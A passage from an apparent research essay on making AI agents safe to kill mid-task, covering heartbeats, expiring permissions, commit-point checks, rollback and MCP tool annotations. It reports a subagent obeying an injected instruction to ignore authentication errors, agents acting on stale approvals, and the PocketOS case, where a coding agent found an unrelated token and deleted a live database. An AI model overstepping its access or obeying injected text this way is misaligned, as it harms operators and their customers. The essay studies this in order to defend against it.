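If Δh is the time between heartbeats, Wmax the greatest age a service accepts and ε the clock error, a subagent can keep working after its parent's death for at most

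Wmax + Δh + ε.

Here that is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, plus clock error. The extra 10 seconds come from counting age in whole intervals. A heartbeat from the start of interval 100 stays valid until interval 104 begins, 40 seconds later. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In another test, with shorter settings and a limit of 20 seconds, Deochake killed a main agent while five subagents were making tool calls. With one-hour tokens from OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access, the subagents made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds Deochake watched, and their tokens would have stayed valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and then stopped. This is a big improvement, but if each call had issued a refund, 48 refunds would still have gone out after the main agent was killed.

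The method works even if the subagent doesn't cooperate. When Deochake inserted an instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue, the model followed it, but the services refused all ten attempts.

Heartbeats can get lost, just as room renewals can. Deochake simulated 100 subagents over 100 intervals and lost 10% of the heartbeats at random. Services refuse a subagent only after it misses four in a row, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The simulation gave 0.15%, probably because a subagent that misses its first heartbeat has no earlier one to rely on. Allowing for this raises the expected rate to about 0.12%. At 30% loss, the same correction gives 1.2%, close to the simulated 1.24%.

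Correlated failures again do more damage than random ones. Deochake also simulated subagents that forwarded heartbeats to one another. When each subagent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of subagents were cut off from the parent, and services wrongly refused 10.8% of requests no matter how reliable the individual messages were. When each forwarded them to five, every subagent was connected and services wrongly refused no requests. If heartbeats stop altogether, every subagent loses access within about 40 seconds, even though nobody wanted to stop them.

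A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow accepts old heartbeats for longer, and Deochake measured a delay of 70 seconds in that case. A service whose clock runs fast rejects heartbeats sooner and may lock out working agents.

To get through planned disconnections, a parent can sign heartbeats for future intervals and hand them out early. This has the same flaw as a separate process that keeps renewing a room. Three spare heartbeats would raise the worst case from 40 to about 70 seconds, unless the operator can reach the services and replace the parent's key.

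### Permission that ends with a subtask

An agent may also keep a permission long after it stops needing it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and needs brief access to a second. The paper's software, PORTICO, grants access to the second file on request and withdraws it when the tests pass, so the permission ends on a trusted event rather than after a set time. The agent can't extend or end the permission by announcing that a subtask is complete, because PORTICO ignores such claims.

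Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents completed all ten test tasks with both. When they later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted cases where the reuse would have been a forbidden write, PORTICO blocked all six writes and the other version carried them all out. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

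Withdrawing a permission too early is like releasing a room the agent still needs. On real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. With PORTICO, some permissions closed before the work was done, and some agents didn't ask for new ones.

An event alone is a poor trigger for ending a permission. If the permission ends when the tests pass and someone kills the agent before then, the permission stays open. The monitor should therefore also withdraw permissions when the agent's process ends, and a time limit should end them if the monitor fails to detect the exit.

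### Checking at the moment of the change

A service has to check a permission and make the change in one indivisible step, as with a fence. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops this into a rule that the service must find, at the commit point, at least one complete, current approval for exactly this change. Real products have broken this rule. Of 17 security flaws that vendors had fixed in three agent products, five let an approval survive a later change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

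Agents mostly don't detect such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid permission.

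| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. A notice worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, but most of the other models rarely used it. A notice also doesn't help if the agent is dead and a leftover worker is making the calls, so the service needs to check.

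That is harder when one service records approvals and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a permit that expires and works only once, for one exact change. The second service makes the change and uses up the permit in a single indivisible step. If the permit lasts for time τ and each clock is within ε of the correct time, the change can happen at most τ + 2ε after the permit was issued. Withdrawing the approval during that time doesn't cancel the permit.

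A short permit limits the damage, but it can expire before a legitimate caller uses it. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost none of their changes finished within 100 milliseconds, but about 99% finished within a second. On cloud machines, with a separate process for each worker, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. Most of the difference came from delays inside the shared client program, so a faster caller can make a much shorter permit practical.

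Such permits could also help after a kill, although Santos-Grueiro's proofs don't cover crash recovery. If a payment service accepts a charge only with a valid permit, a successor can wait until the permit has expired, plus a margin for clock error and slow lookups, and then check for the charge. If the charge isn't there, that request will never go through.

### Effects that outlast the permission

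Effects that a service has already accepted remain after the agent's permission expires. A hotel checks the agent's credential when it takes a booking, but not again when the guest arrives. By then the booking is the hotel's own record and no longer depends on the agent. Similarly, in Zhu and Wang's example, a remote worker could still turn the reservation into a purchase after the operator had revoked the agent's token.

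An effect needs its own end date to disappear by itself. Suppose an agent runs a weekend sale by cutting the price of a kettle on Friday and raising it on Sunday. If someone kills the agent on Saturday, the sale never ends. If the shop's system accepts a sale price with a closing time, the agent can set both in a single call on Friday, and the price goes back up on Sunday whether or not the agent is still running. Orders placed at the sale price still stand.

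## How far the design reaches in open-ended tasks

A designer can list in advance every step of charging a card or rotating a key. In an open-ended task, such as "find us cheaper office chairs" or "look after our servers", the agent chooses its steps as it goes. Some of those steps need answers from other people, some give away information, and many go through general tools such as a shell or a browser. Each of these makes the agent's actions harder to stage or undo.

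### Steps that need a real answer

Suppose an agent has to buy 40 office chairs. It asks a supplier for a price, and the supplier quotes $220 a chair. The agent offers $190, the supplier replies with $200, and the agent accepts. Staging can't cover this whole exchange, for three reasons:

1. The agent can't choose its next email until it has the supplier's answer to the last one.
2. The supplier answers only emails that have arrived.
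3. Once an email has arrived, nobody can take it back.

The agent therefore has to commit two emails while the task is still unfinished, and someone may kill it after either one.

Researchers who study crash recovery have long dealt with a version of this problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews ways for a group of programs to return to a saved state after a crash. If one program goes back to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to go back too, or it will have received something that was never sent. But a printer can't unprint a page, and a cash machine can't take back money it has paid out. This creates the output commit problem: before the system sends output to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever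 fails later.

In the negotiation, suppose the harness saves its state at 2:00, sends the $190 offer at 2:05 and loses power at 2:06. It restarts from the 2:00 state, which doesn't include the offer. The model might now offer $185, and the supplier would have two different offers from the same buyer. To prevent this, the harness has to save the offer before sending it.

Some of the methods Elnozahy and colleagues review rebuild a lost state by giving the program the same inputs again. That wouldn't reliably recover the offer, because a language model may write something different the second time.

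These precautions keep a restarted agent consistent with what it has already told the supplier. They don't help the supplier if nobody restarts the agent. For that, each email has to leave an acceptable situation even if it is the last one the supplier ever gets, which is often possible:

| Email | If the agent dies right after sending it | How to make that acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a price | The supplier writes a quote that nobody reads | Usually acceptable already |
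| Offers $190 a chair | The supplier may accept, count on the sale and turn away another buyer | State that the offer ends on Friday and needs a manager's signature |
| Accepts $200 a chair | Forty chairs arrive that nobody is expecting | Have the purchasing system record the order and queue the acceptance in one transaction |

The safer wording gives a supplier less reason to set chairs aside, because every offer still needs a signature. The agent could avoid the back-and-forth by offering to pay anything up to $200, but then it would probably pay $200. It could also draft replies to every answer it expects. With five likely answers in each of two rounds, it would have to prepare for 25 possible exchanges, and the supplier may still say something else, for example that only stools are left. A negotiation can be kill-safe, but it will often be slower or lead to a worse deal.

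### Information that has got out

If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, it can ask the company to delete the list, but it can't make anyone who has read the list forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Their rules don't let an operator cite a backup as a reason to lower that rating.

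This matters more in open-ended tasks because an agent reveals information in almost every question it asks. For example, a request for a price on 40 chairs suggests that the company is expanding.

Even a call that only reads can give information away. When an agent opens a web page, the site's owner sees the requested address, and the agent may have put private data in it. Waghmare and Sufi tested how approval rules handle this by replaying recorded runs of agents on test tasks. In 29 of the runs, an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. A rule that required approval before every change would have caught 18 of those actions. A second rule, which also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read any data, would have caught all 29, with only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The replay can't show whether a person would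 have refused the harmful requests.

Disclosure can be irreversible without being a problem for kill-safety. Sending an invoice to the right customer is irreversible but acceptable, and sending a customer list to the wrong company does harm whether or not anyone later kills the agent. The kill matters mainly when the agent was going to end the disclosure, for example by removing a contractor's access to a shared folder after an hour. A link that expires after an hour solves most of this problem, although the contractor may have downloaded the files by then.

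What an operator can do about a leak depends on why the information was valuable. Changing a leaked password makes the leak nearly harmless, because the password was valuable only while it worked. But a leaked diagnosis is valuable because it is true, which nobody can change, so the only protection for that kind of information is a check before the agent sends it.

### Safe calls that add up to harm

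Suppose an agent moves a database to a new server. It pauses the backups, copies the data and turns the backups on again. Each call is safe to repeat, and the pause is easy to reverse. But killing the agent while it copies the data leaves the backups paused, and people may not notice until a disk fails.

The backup service can't prevent this by checking each call on its own. Another agent might send the same request to pause the backups because the company is retiring the database. The backups should resume if the first agent is killed, but stay off if the second one is.

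Chen and colleagues state the general problem formally. Let H be everything an agent has done, and π(H) the part of it that a particular safeguard can see. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless and

π(H) = π(H′),

then the safeguard can't reliably decide which one to stop. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarizes them and drafts a message to the team. Reading the logs is necessary and messaging the team is expected. The summary may still reveal the key, perhaps in a form that a search for its exact text would miss. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* traces the same weakness to authorization software that decides each request separately, with no memory of what the agent read earlier.

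The obvious reply is that the agent can declare which calls belong together. A cleanup program that finds the backups paused could then see that the pause was part of an unfinished move. However, the agent may declare the wrong boundaries:

| What the agent declares | What happens after a kill during the copying |
|---|---|
| Pause, copy and resume are one task | Cleanup finds an unfinished task and turns the backups on |
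| The pause is a complete task | Cleanup finds nothing unfinished, and the backups stay off |
| The move and an unrelated paper order are one task | Cleanup turns the backups on but also cancels the paper |

An agent can also fail to declare that a task has ended. If someone kills the agent the next day, cleanup may reverse a successful move.

Setting a task's boundary too wide usually wastes work, but setting it too narrow can hide damage, so it is safer for the harness to set the boundary and treat each user request as one task. Cordon, the software that Chen and colleagues built, takes roughly this approach. It attaches each call to the current task and requires later calls to stay in that task, so an agent can't escape a check by splitting up its work. Cordon starts a new transaction when there is a new task or the agent's authority changes.

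A tool that pauses the backups for only two hours would make the boundary unnecessary, because the pause ends by itself, like the sale price with a closing time. The copying would then have to finish within two hours. Tool builders can do this for every pair of calls they think of, but an agent with many tools will find combinations that nobody considered.

Some assignments, such as looking after servers, also have no end, so the harness can't hold back the agent's changes until the job is finished. Someone has to divide the work into smaller tasks, but actions in separate tasks can still combine to cause harm. An agent might read a salary file for one task on Monday and use what it learned in a public post for another on Thursday.

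### Shells, browsers and screens

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can list a folder or wipe a drive, and a browser can open a news page or close a bank account. No tool contract can state in advance whether a call to either is reversible, because that depends on what the agent types or clicks. Agents also need these tools most when nobody has built a specific tool for the job, which is common in open-ended work.

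Software can try to classify commands by their text, but this is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command starting with SELECT, which normally just reads data, may call a function that does more than read. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a routine-looking helper script added data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers.

Controlling where the command runs works better. Cordon gives each command a temporary copy of the working folder and blocks the network by default. Afterwards it lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted and treats them as staged changes, so the shell command needs no contract. If the command needs the network, Cordon can restrict it to approved sites, but anything it does there takes effect immediately instead of being staged. A shell confined to one machine can therefore be kill-safe, but a shell command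 that charges a card is as risky as a direct call to the payment service.

Websites and other graphical applications are harder to contain, because a click may immediately change a live service. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, software meant to rebuild a kind of contract from what the screen shows. It tracks the values the user wants, the values that must stay the same and the values now on the screen. If the user postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not.

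TaskVM carries out the changes with ordinary clicks and keystrokes. A separate call to the model then checks new screenshots before TaskVM accepts the task as complete. TaskVM labels each action as reversible, open to compensation or irreversible. If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM works out the undo steps from its record of finished actions, and it marks and locks the items it can't restore.

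TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from the screen and 17 for one that planned first. It restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for a rollback. The other two agents failed to do so in all 3 and all 5 of their rollback trials, but they had no restore command, so the comparison mostly shows that agents need one. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that worked directly from the screen.

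These tests paused agents but didn't kill TaskVM itself. If TaskVM's records were stored on another machine, a cleanup program could recover the goal, the finished actions and any old values that had appeared on the screen. It could then reverse some changes through the same buttons a person would use.

Other parts of a contract can't come from the screen. A "Pay" button normally gives the agent nowhere to enter an idempotency key, so if the agent is killed just after the click, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. A calendar page may not show that the site emailed all the guests when the agent moved the meeting. Yang and colleagues also used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to act and to check, so it might misread a page the same way in both roles.

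### How much of a task can be rolled back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a measure of how far an agent can go back. They put each tool in one of four classes: "Idempotent" (I), reversible (R), compensable (K) or irreversible (X). For a task T, the reversibility ratio is

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in I or R) ÷ (number of available tools).

They use "Idempotent" only for tools that change nothing, such as one that reads a file. The ordinary definition also covers a $40 charge made with an idempotency key, even though the charge takes the customer's money.

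Suppose the chair-buying agent has eight tools. Four only read data, two make changes the agent can reverse exactly, one sends email and one pays. Zhai and colleagues count email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. The other six tools count toward ρ, so ρ = 6/8, or 0.75.

They then conclude that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable undo costs. With ρ = 0.75, that would be at least 10 actions in a 40-step run. But this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often and all those actions turn out to need undoing. If it reads 37 pages and sends three emails, there are at most three such actions. Because ρ is a share of the agent's tools, estimating the number for a particular task also requires counting the calls to each tool. By the labels in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, about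 68% of tools would count toward ρ.

The labels can also miss what makes an action irreversible. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a test in which an agent needs a review board's approval before it changes a field. The tool is reversible, since someone can reset the field afterwards. But if the agent goes ahead without approval, resetting the field doesn't supply the missing authorization.

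A simpler result from Zhai and colleagues is better supported. Once an agent has taken an action that turns out to be wrong and can't be exactly undone, no better model or planner can avoid the loss. The designer has to change the tools or the order of the steps.

Their experiments also suggest that a rollback doesn't have to discard all finished work. They gave agents simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps and, partway through, changed the request to contradict something the agent had already done. Agents that undid their work only back to the first conflict discarded 0.78 finished actions per run, while agents that started again discarded 11.41. The quality of the results was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. Unlike a killed agent, these agents were still running and knew what had changed.

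Few systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Counting calls gives a much more reassuring picture than counting tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API, using Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess each call in its context. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

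The method could miss a lot because the researchers couldn't link calls into sessions. They couldn't have seen, for example, that a seemingly harmless pause in backups was the first half of an unfinished job. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times. Deployments that make many calls also weigh more in the sample, and some calls were probably tests with no real effects. The data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and people may now give agents riskier work.

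The 0.8% is also a share of all calls, including those that only read. If three quarters of the calls were reads, for example, 3.2% of the rest would be irreversible. A call outside the 0.8% may still have no undo procedure in place.

Even if the figure is exactly right, irreversible calls can account for most of the harm. Let s be their share of all calls, and suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a mistake in any call. If a mistake in an irreversible call costs R times as much on average as a mistake in another call, irreversible calls account for this share of the total harm:

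sR ÷ (sR + 1 − s).

With s = 0.008, irreversible calls cause more than half of the harm when R is above 124, and 89% of it when R is 1,000. A wrong edit that takes a minute to fix might cost $1, while a payment to a fraudster could easily cost thousands.

A small share of irreversible calls can affect a large share of tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, such calls probably cluster, so that many coding tasks have none and a customer-service agent makes one in almost every conversation.

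### Few, late and separately approved

Where a task needs irreversible steps, the best fallback is to gather them into a few calls, make those calls as late as possible and have someone approve them separately. Timing matters because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. If the chair-buying agent pays a deposit before comparing suppliers, a better offer the next day may be of little use.

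With ten suppliers, the agent could work like this:

1. Read the catalogs, check the budget and draft ten requests for prices. Nothing has left the company yet.
2. Send all ten requests after one approval.
3. Compare the answers, draft counteroffers to the best five suppliers and send them after a second approval. Each offer has an end date.
4. Choose a supplier, then submit the acceptance and the deposit together for a third approval.

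That makes 17 irreversible actions but only three approvals. The agent has to wait for answers twice, so it needs at least three batches. Killing the agent between batches leaves some unread quotes and a few offers that will lapse.

A kill in the middle of a batch can still do harm, so the sequence of actions within it matters. The agent should send the acceptance before the deposit, because a supplier who is waiting for a deposit will ask about it, but a deposit with no order attached may be hard to trace. It is safer still to put the approved batch in an outbox, with a fence to block sending if an operator kills the agent because the order is wrong.

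Batches also make approval more realistic, because people are unlikely to read a large number of separate requests carefully. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the rule that caught all 29 harmful actions would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 harmless calls, more than one in five. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request.

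Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching and intervening. That works only if they notice a problem before the irreversible step, which is another reason to put that step late.

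Each approval should cover the exact batch, and the service should check at the commit point that the approval still holds, as Santos-Grueiro proposes.

A batch can go out of date while it waits, like any staged work, and a version check may then block it needlessly. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot after reading that it has passed validation. A routine audit update and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failure makes the promotion unsafe. The service could instead check whether the snapshot is still valid, but this works only if the designer has listed every condition that matters.

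This fallback doesn't help when stopping is itself dangerous, as with the reactor, or in an emergency that leaves no time for a second approval. A customer-service agent also can't save its replies for the end of the day, because each customer is waiting for one. The designer can instead treat every reply as a small task that has to end acceptably, and limit what a single reply may promise, for example to a $50 refund.

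## Who has to build it

A $50 limit on refunds works only if software enforces it, because a model can ignore an instruction. The payment service could enforce it most reliably, but the company running the agent doesn't control that service. Many other protections have the same problem. For example, a company can't make an airline accept idempotency keys, though it can stage file changes on its own machines.

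| Party | What it alone can do |
|---|---|
| Service provider | Accept keys, preview a call under its own rules, keep deleted data for a while, reject late requests and end holds on time |
| Protocol body | Give these features a common form, so that one harness can use them at any service |
| Harness maker | Save keys and undo records before each call, somewhere that survives a kill |
| Deployer | Decide which services the agent may use, and name the person who cleans up |
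| Model developer | Train models to use the features and to stop when something blocks them |
| Regulator | Require protection from companies that gain little by building it |

### A database deleted in one call

The provider's part is the hardest to replace, as a deletion in April 2026 showed. PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, kept its database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. On April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine job in PocketOS's test environment. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also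 worked for deleting data. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database, in a single request that took nine seconds.

Nobody could realistically have killed the agent in time, and killing it afterwards would have changed nothing. Whether the data survived depended on how Railway handled deletions.

Railway had two ways to delete a volume. If a customer used the website's dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours so the customer could change their mind. If a program sent the request through the API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms this difference. Abdelwahab's post about the code behind delayed deletion explains that the code deleted a volume at once if the delay option was off or if required details, such as the user, were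 missing. Delaying the deletion whenever a detail is missing would be safer.

Early reports that PocketOS had permanently lost its data were wrong. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether any data could be recovered. The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

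Railway then recovered the database, and the founder announced the recovery on April 27. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the database, "apparently in full". Abdelwahab explains that the delete call had also made the backups look unavailable.

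Crane and Abdelwahab also differ about access tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway announces in *Changelog #0288* (May 1, 2026) that it now keeps the data for 48 hours when a volume is deleted through the API, too. It also delays deleting the backups, and Abdelwahab promises to look again at how customers create tokens.

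These changes fix the worst of the problem, but somebody still has to act within 48 hours. According to Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the company emails a restoration link to the customer's administrators and freezes the volume in the meantime. If an unattended agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and then crashes, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before the team returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. Even if someone notices sooner, the database is offline until they restore it. Soft deletion would have saved PocketOS's data, but the rental companies might still have had no access to it on Saturday morning.

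### What a wrapper can't supply

A deployer could avoid waiting for providers by putting its own software in front of every service, as miclchen proposes. But in the PocketOS deletion, the agent found a token and called Railway directly, which would have bypassed a wrapper around its usual tools. The deployer can block every other network route out of the agent's sandbox, but a leaked token also works from other machines, so only the service itself receives every request.

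Suppose, though, that every call does go through the wrapper. What it can do still depends on the service:

| Missing from the service | What a wrapper can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | Send each request only once | Resend safely after a lost reply, or block a second copy that the network delivers |
| Query | Log everything it sends | Find out whether the last request took effect |
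| Expiry | Cancel a hold when its own timer runs out | End the hold if the wrapper has died or lost its connection |
| Fence | Stop sending requests | Reject a request that has already left |
| Soft deletion | Copy the data before it forwards a deletion | Bring back anything it had no permission to read |

When a service has neither a key nor a query, the wrapper must risk either a missing action or a duplicate. Let q be the chance that a request with a lost reply never ran, M the cost of a missing action and D the cost of a duplicate. The expected cost is qM if the wrapper gives up and (1 − q)D if it resends the request. For the $40 charge, suppose q is 30%, a missing charge costs the shop $40, and a double charge costs it $100 in staff time and lost goodwill. Giving up then costs $12 on average and resending costs $70, so the wrapper should give up. With a key, the wrapper could resend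 the request and avoid nearly all of the $12 average loss.

Automatic expiry matters most when the agent is killed. If a hotel's booking system has no holds, a wrapper can book a room and cancel it after ten minutes unless the agent confirms. But if the wrapper runs on the same machine as the agent, a power cut stops both and the room stays booked. Running the wrapper on another machine avoids this, but it may still be unable to reach the hotel's system when it needs to cancel. If the hotel's system provides holds and ends them itself, the room is released even when the outside software has stopped.

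A wrapper is still worth building where services have good contracts, because it can use the contracts more consistently than a model does, as Li's tests with keys showed. It can also work alone for files and unsent drafts, because the deployer controls where they are stored.

### Would better models be enough?

One could argue that tool contracts are a temporary fix, and that better models will handle failures without them.

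This is partly right for failures that a lookup can resolve. Li found that, for these failures, removing the instruction to do everything exactly once made the weaker and faster models produce markedly more duplicates but didn't affect the strongest ones. A better model might also have asked Crane before deleting anything.

But when a request may still be in flight, Li's proof applies to any model, however capable. After a hard kill, there may be no model running, so its skill helps only through what it did beforehand. A careful model could do quite a lot in advance, such as choosing a hotel that offers expiring holds over one that doesn't, or drafting its messages before sending any. But it can choose expiring holds only if some hotel offers them.

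PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model at the time, with written rules against destructive commands. Current models are much more capable and probably make this kind of mistake less often, but whether anyone can reverse a bad deletion still depends on Railway's delete call. Operators will also have fewer reasons to kill a better agent, but power cuts will be just as common.

Model developers seem to have little left to do on keys, since Li's agents nearly always used them when they could. Developers could still train models to include a key on the first attempt, reuse it on any retry, and report any action that may have happened twice.

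Developers can also commit to how a model behaves when someone wants to stop it. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that requires Microsoft's own models to accept being shut down and to give up on a task if they can only finish it by getting around a rule. At the time, Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

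The promise to accept shutdown is useful, but it doesn't affect what an agent leaves behind when it stops. The rule about giving up would have helped more at PocketOS, where the agent ran into a credential problem and looked for another way in.

### How tools describe themselves

A harness needs information about a service's features to use them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach four "annotations" to each tool. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes these annotations and what the client, the software on the agent's side, should assume when the server leaves one out.

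| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same details? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

The defaults are sensibly cautious, and they remain the same in the July 2026 version, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python programmers.

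The four answers leave out a lot that matters for kill-safety, though. Charging a card or sending an email arguably only adds something, so a server could truthfully label either one as non-destructive even though nobody can fully reverse it. A server could also label the charge as idempotent because it accepts a key, without mentioning that it deletes keys after 30 minutes. A harness that relied on that label to retry Friday's charge on Monday could charge the card twice.

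Li's test environment shows what a fuller description might contain. Each tool's description lists the fields that identify the intended action, the call that looks up its result, how long a change takes to appear in that lookup, and the action that compensates for the change. These descriptions were available to the recovery software but not to the models. This works well after a kill because a cleanup program can read the descriptions when no model is running. The descriptions would also have to state how long the service keeps keys, when each undo window closes, and whether the service supports previews, fences and expiry.

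MCP's annotations are also only hints, and the protocol doesn't enforce them. A server can label a tool as read-only and still delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from a server they don't trust. Model Context Protocol's March post adds that an annotation that is useful only if it's true is really a contract, and something other than a hint has to enforce it. By that standard, most of what kill-safety needs is a contract, because a false claim that a charge is safe to repeat can lead directly to a customer paying twice.

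The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without asking again. A harness could save the annotations when the user approves the server and ask for new approval if they change. This wouldn't catch a server that changes its behavior but not its annotations.

There seems to be no published audit of how many servers set their annotations correctly. Model Context Protocol's post says that many servers ship without any, but gives no figure. The closest is a comparison by Waghmare and Sufi, who converted the annotations of 481 tools into their own reversibility classes. They classed read-only tools as making no change and all other open-world tools as irreversible. Of the rest, they classed non-destructive tools as restorable and destructive ones as hard to recover.

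The result differed from the registry's label for 118 tools, about a quarter. The annotations were more cautious for 85 of them and less cautious for 33. Under the approval rule that Waghmare and Sufi used, relying on annotations would have skipped approval for 20 tools whose registry labels required it, and required approval for 41 whose labels didn't.

They point out that this isn't an error rate, because the registry's draft labels may be wrong instead. Some differences were also inevitable, since no combination of annotations leads to the class for limited compensation. The comparison also leaves out the idempotent hint, which matters most after a lost reply. A deployer can check that hint by sending the same charge twice in a provider's test environment and counting how many charges result.

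MCP also doesn't directly enforce idempotency, according to the NSA, so protecting against repeated calls falls to the client's side, where developers often handle it badly or forget it. The July version makes this more pressing because, if a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the request is lost and the client has to send it again under a new identifier, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). Repeating a lookup does no harm, but a charge sent without an idempotency key may already have gone through, and the server can't tell from the new identifier that the second request is a repeat.

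A tool can accept a key as one of its ordinary inputs. But the list of changes doesn't include a standard field for keys, so a harness built to work with any server has no fixed place to put one. Adding that field, with a statement of how long the server keeps each key, is probably the most useful thing the protocol's maintainers could do for kill-safety. They have set up an interest group to consider new annotations and related proposals, including checks that run before a call.

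### Keeping records and naming who cleans up

Only harness makers can have a record saved at the right moment, just before a call is sent. If the harness can't save the key and the undo record somewhere that outlives the agent, it should not send the call. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal details. With logs like that, an operator would have to search each service after a kill to find what the agent had changed.

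The harness also controls what people see when they approve an action. According to the Model Context Protocol's post, in March 2026 no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them.

Deployers have to decide which tools are good enough. A sensible rule is to give an agent write access to a service only if a named person could deal in time with whatever a kill during any call leaves behind. That person needs their own credentials and must know where the records are and when each undo window closes. At Railway, for instance, the restoration email goes to administrators, so at least one of them has to read email at weekends.

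Some of this is ordinary good practice. A recent backup stored with a second company would have reduced PocketOS's losses regardless of how Railway's delete call worked. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

The deployer should also test the arrangement by running the agent in a copy of the real system, killing it at random points, and asking the named person to clean up using only the saved records. If that person has to ask the agent what it was doing, the records aren't good enough.

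### Who pays for it

The provider pays to build soft deletion or idempotency keys, but most of the benefit goes to agent users and their customers. This can delay a fix, as Railway's history suggests. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, reports that the user deleted the wrong volume through the same API call and asks for the production data back. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

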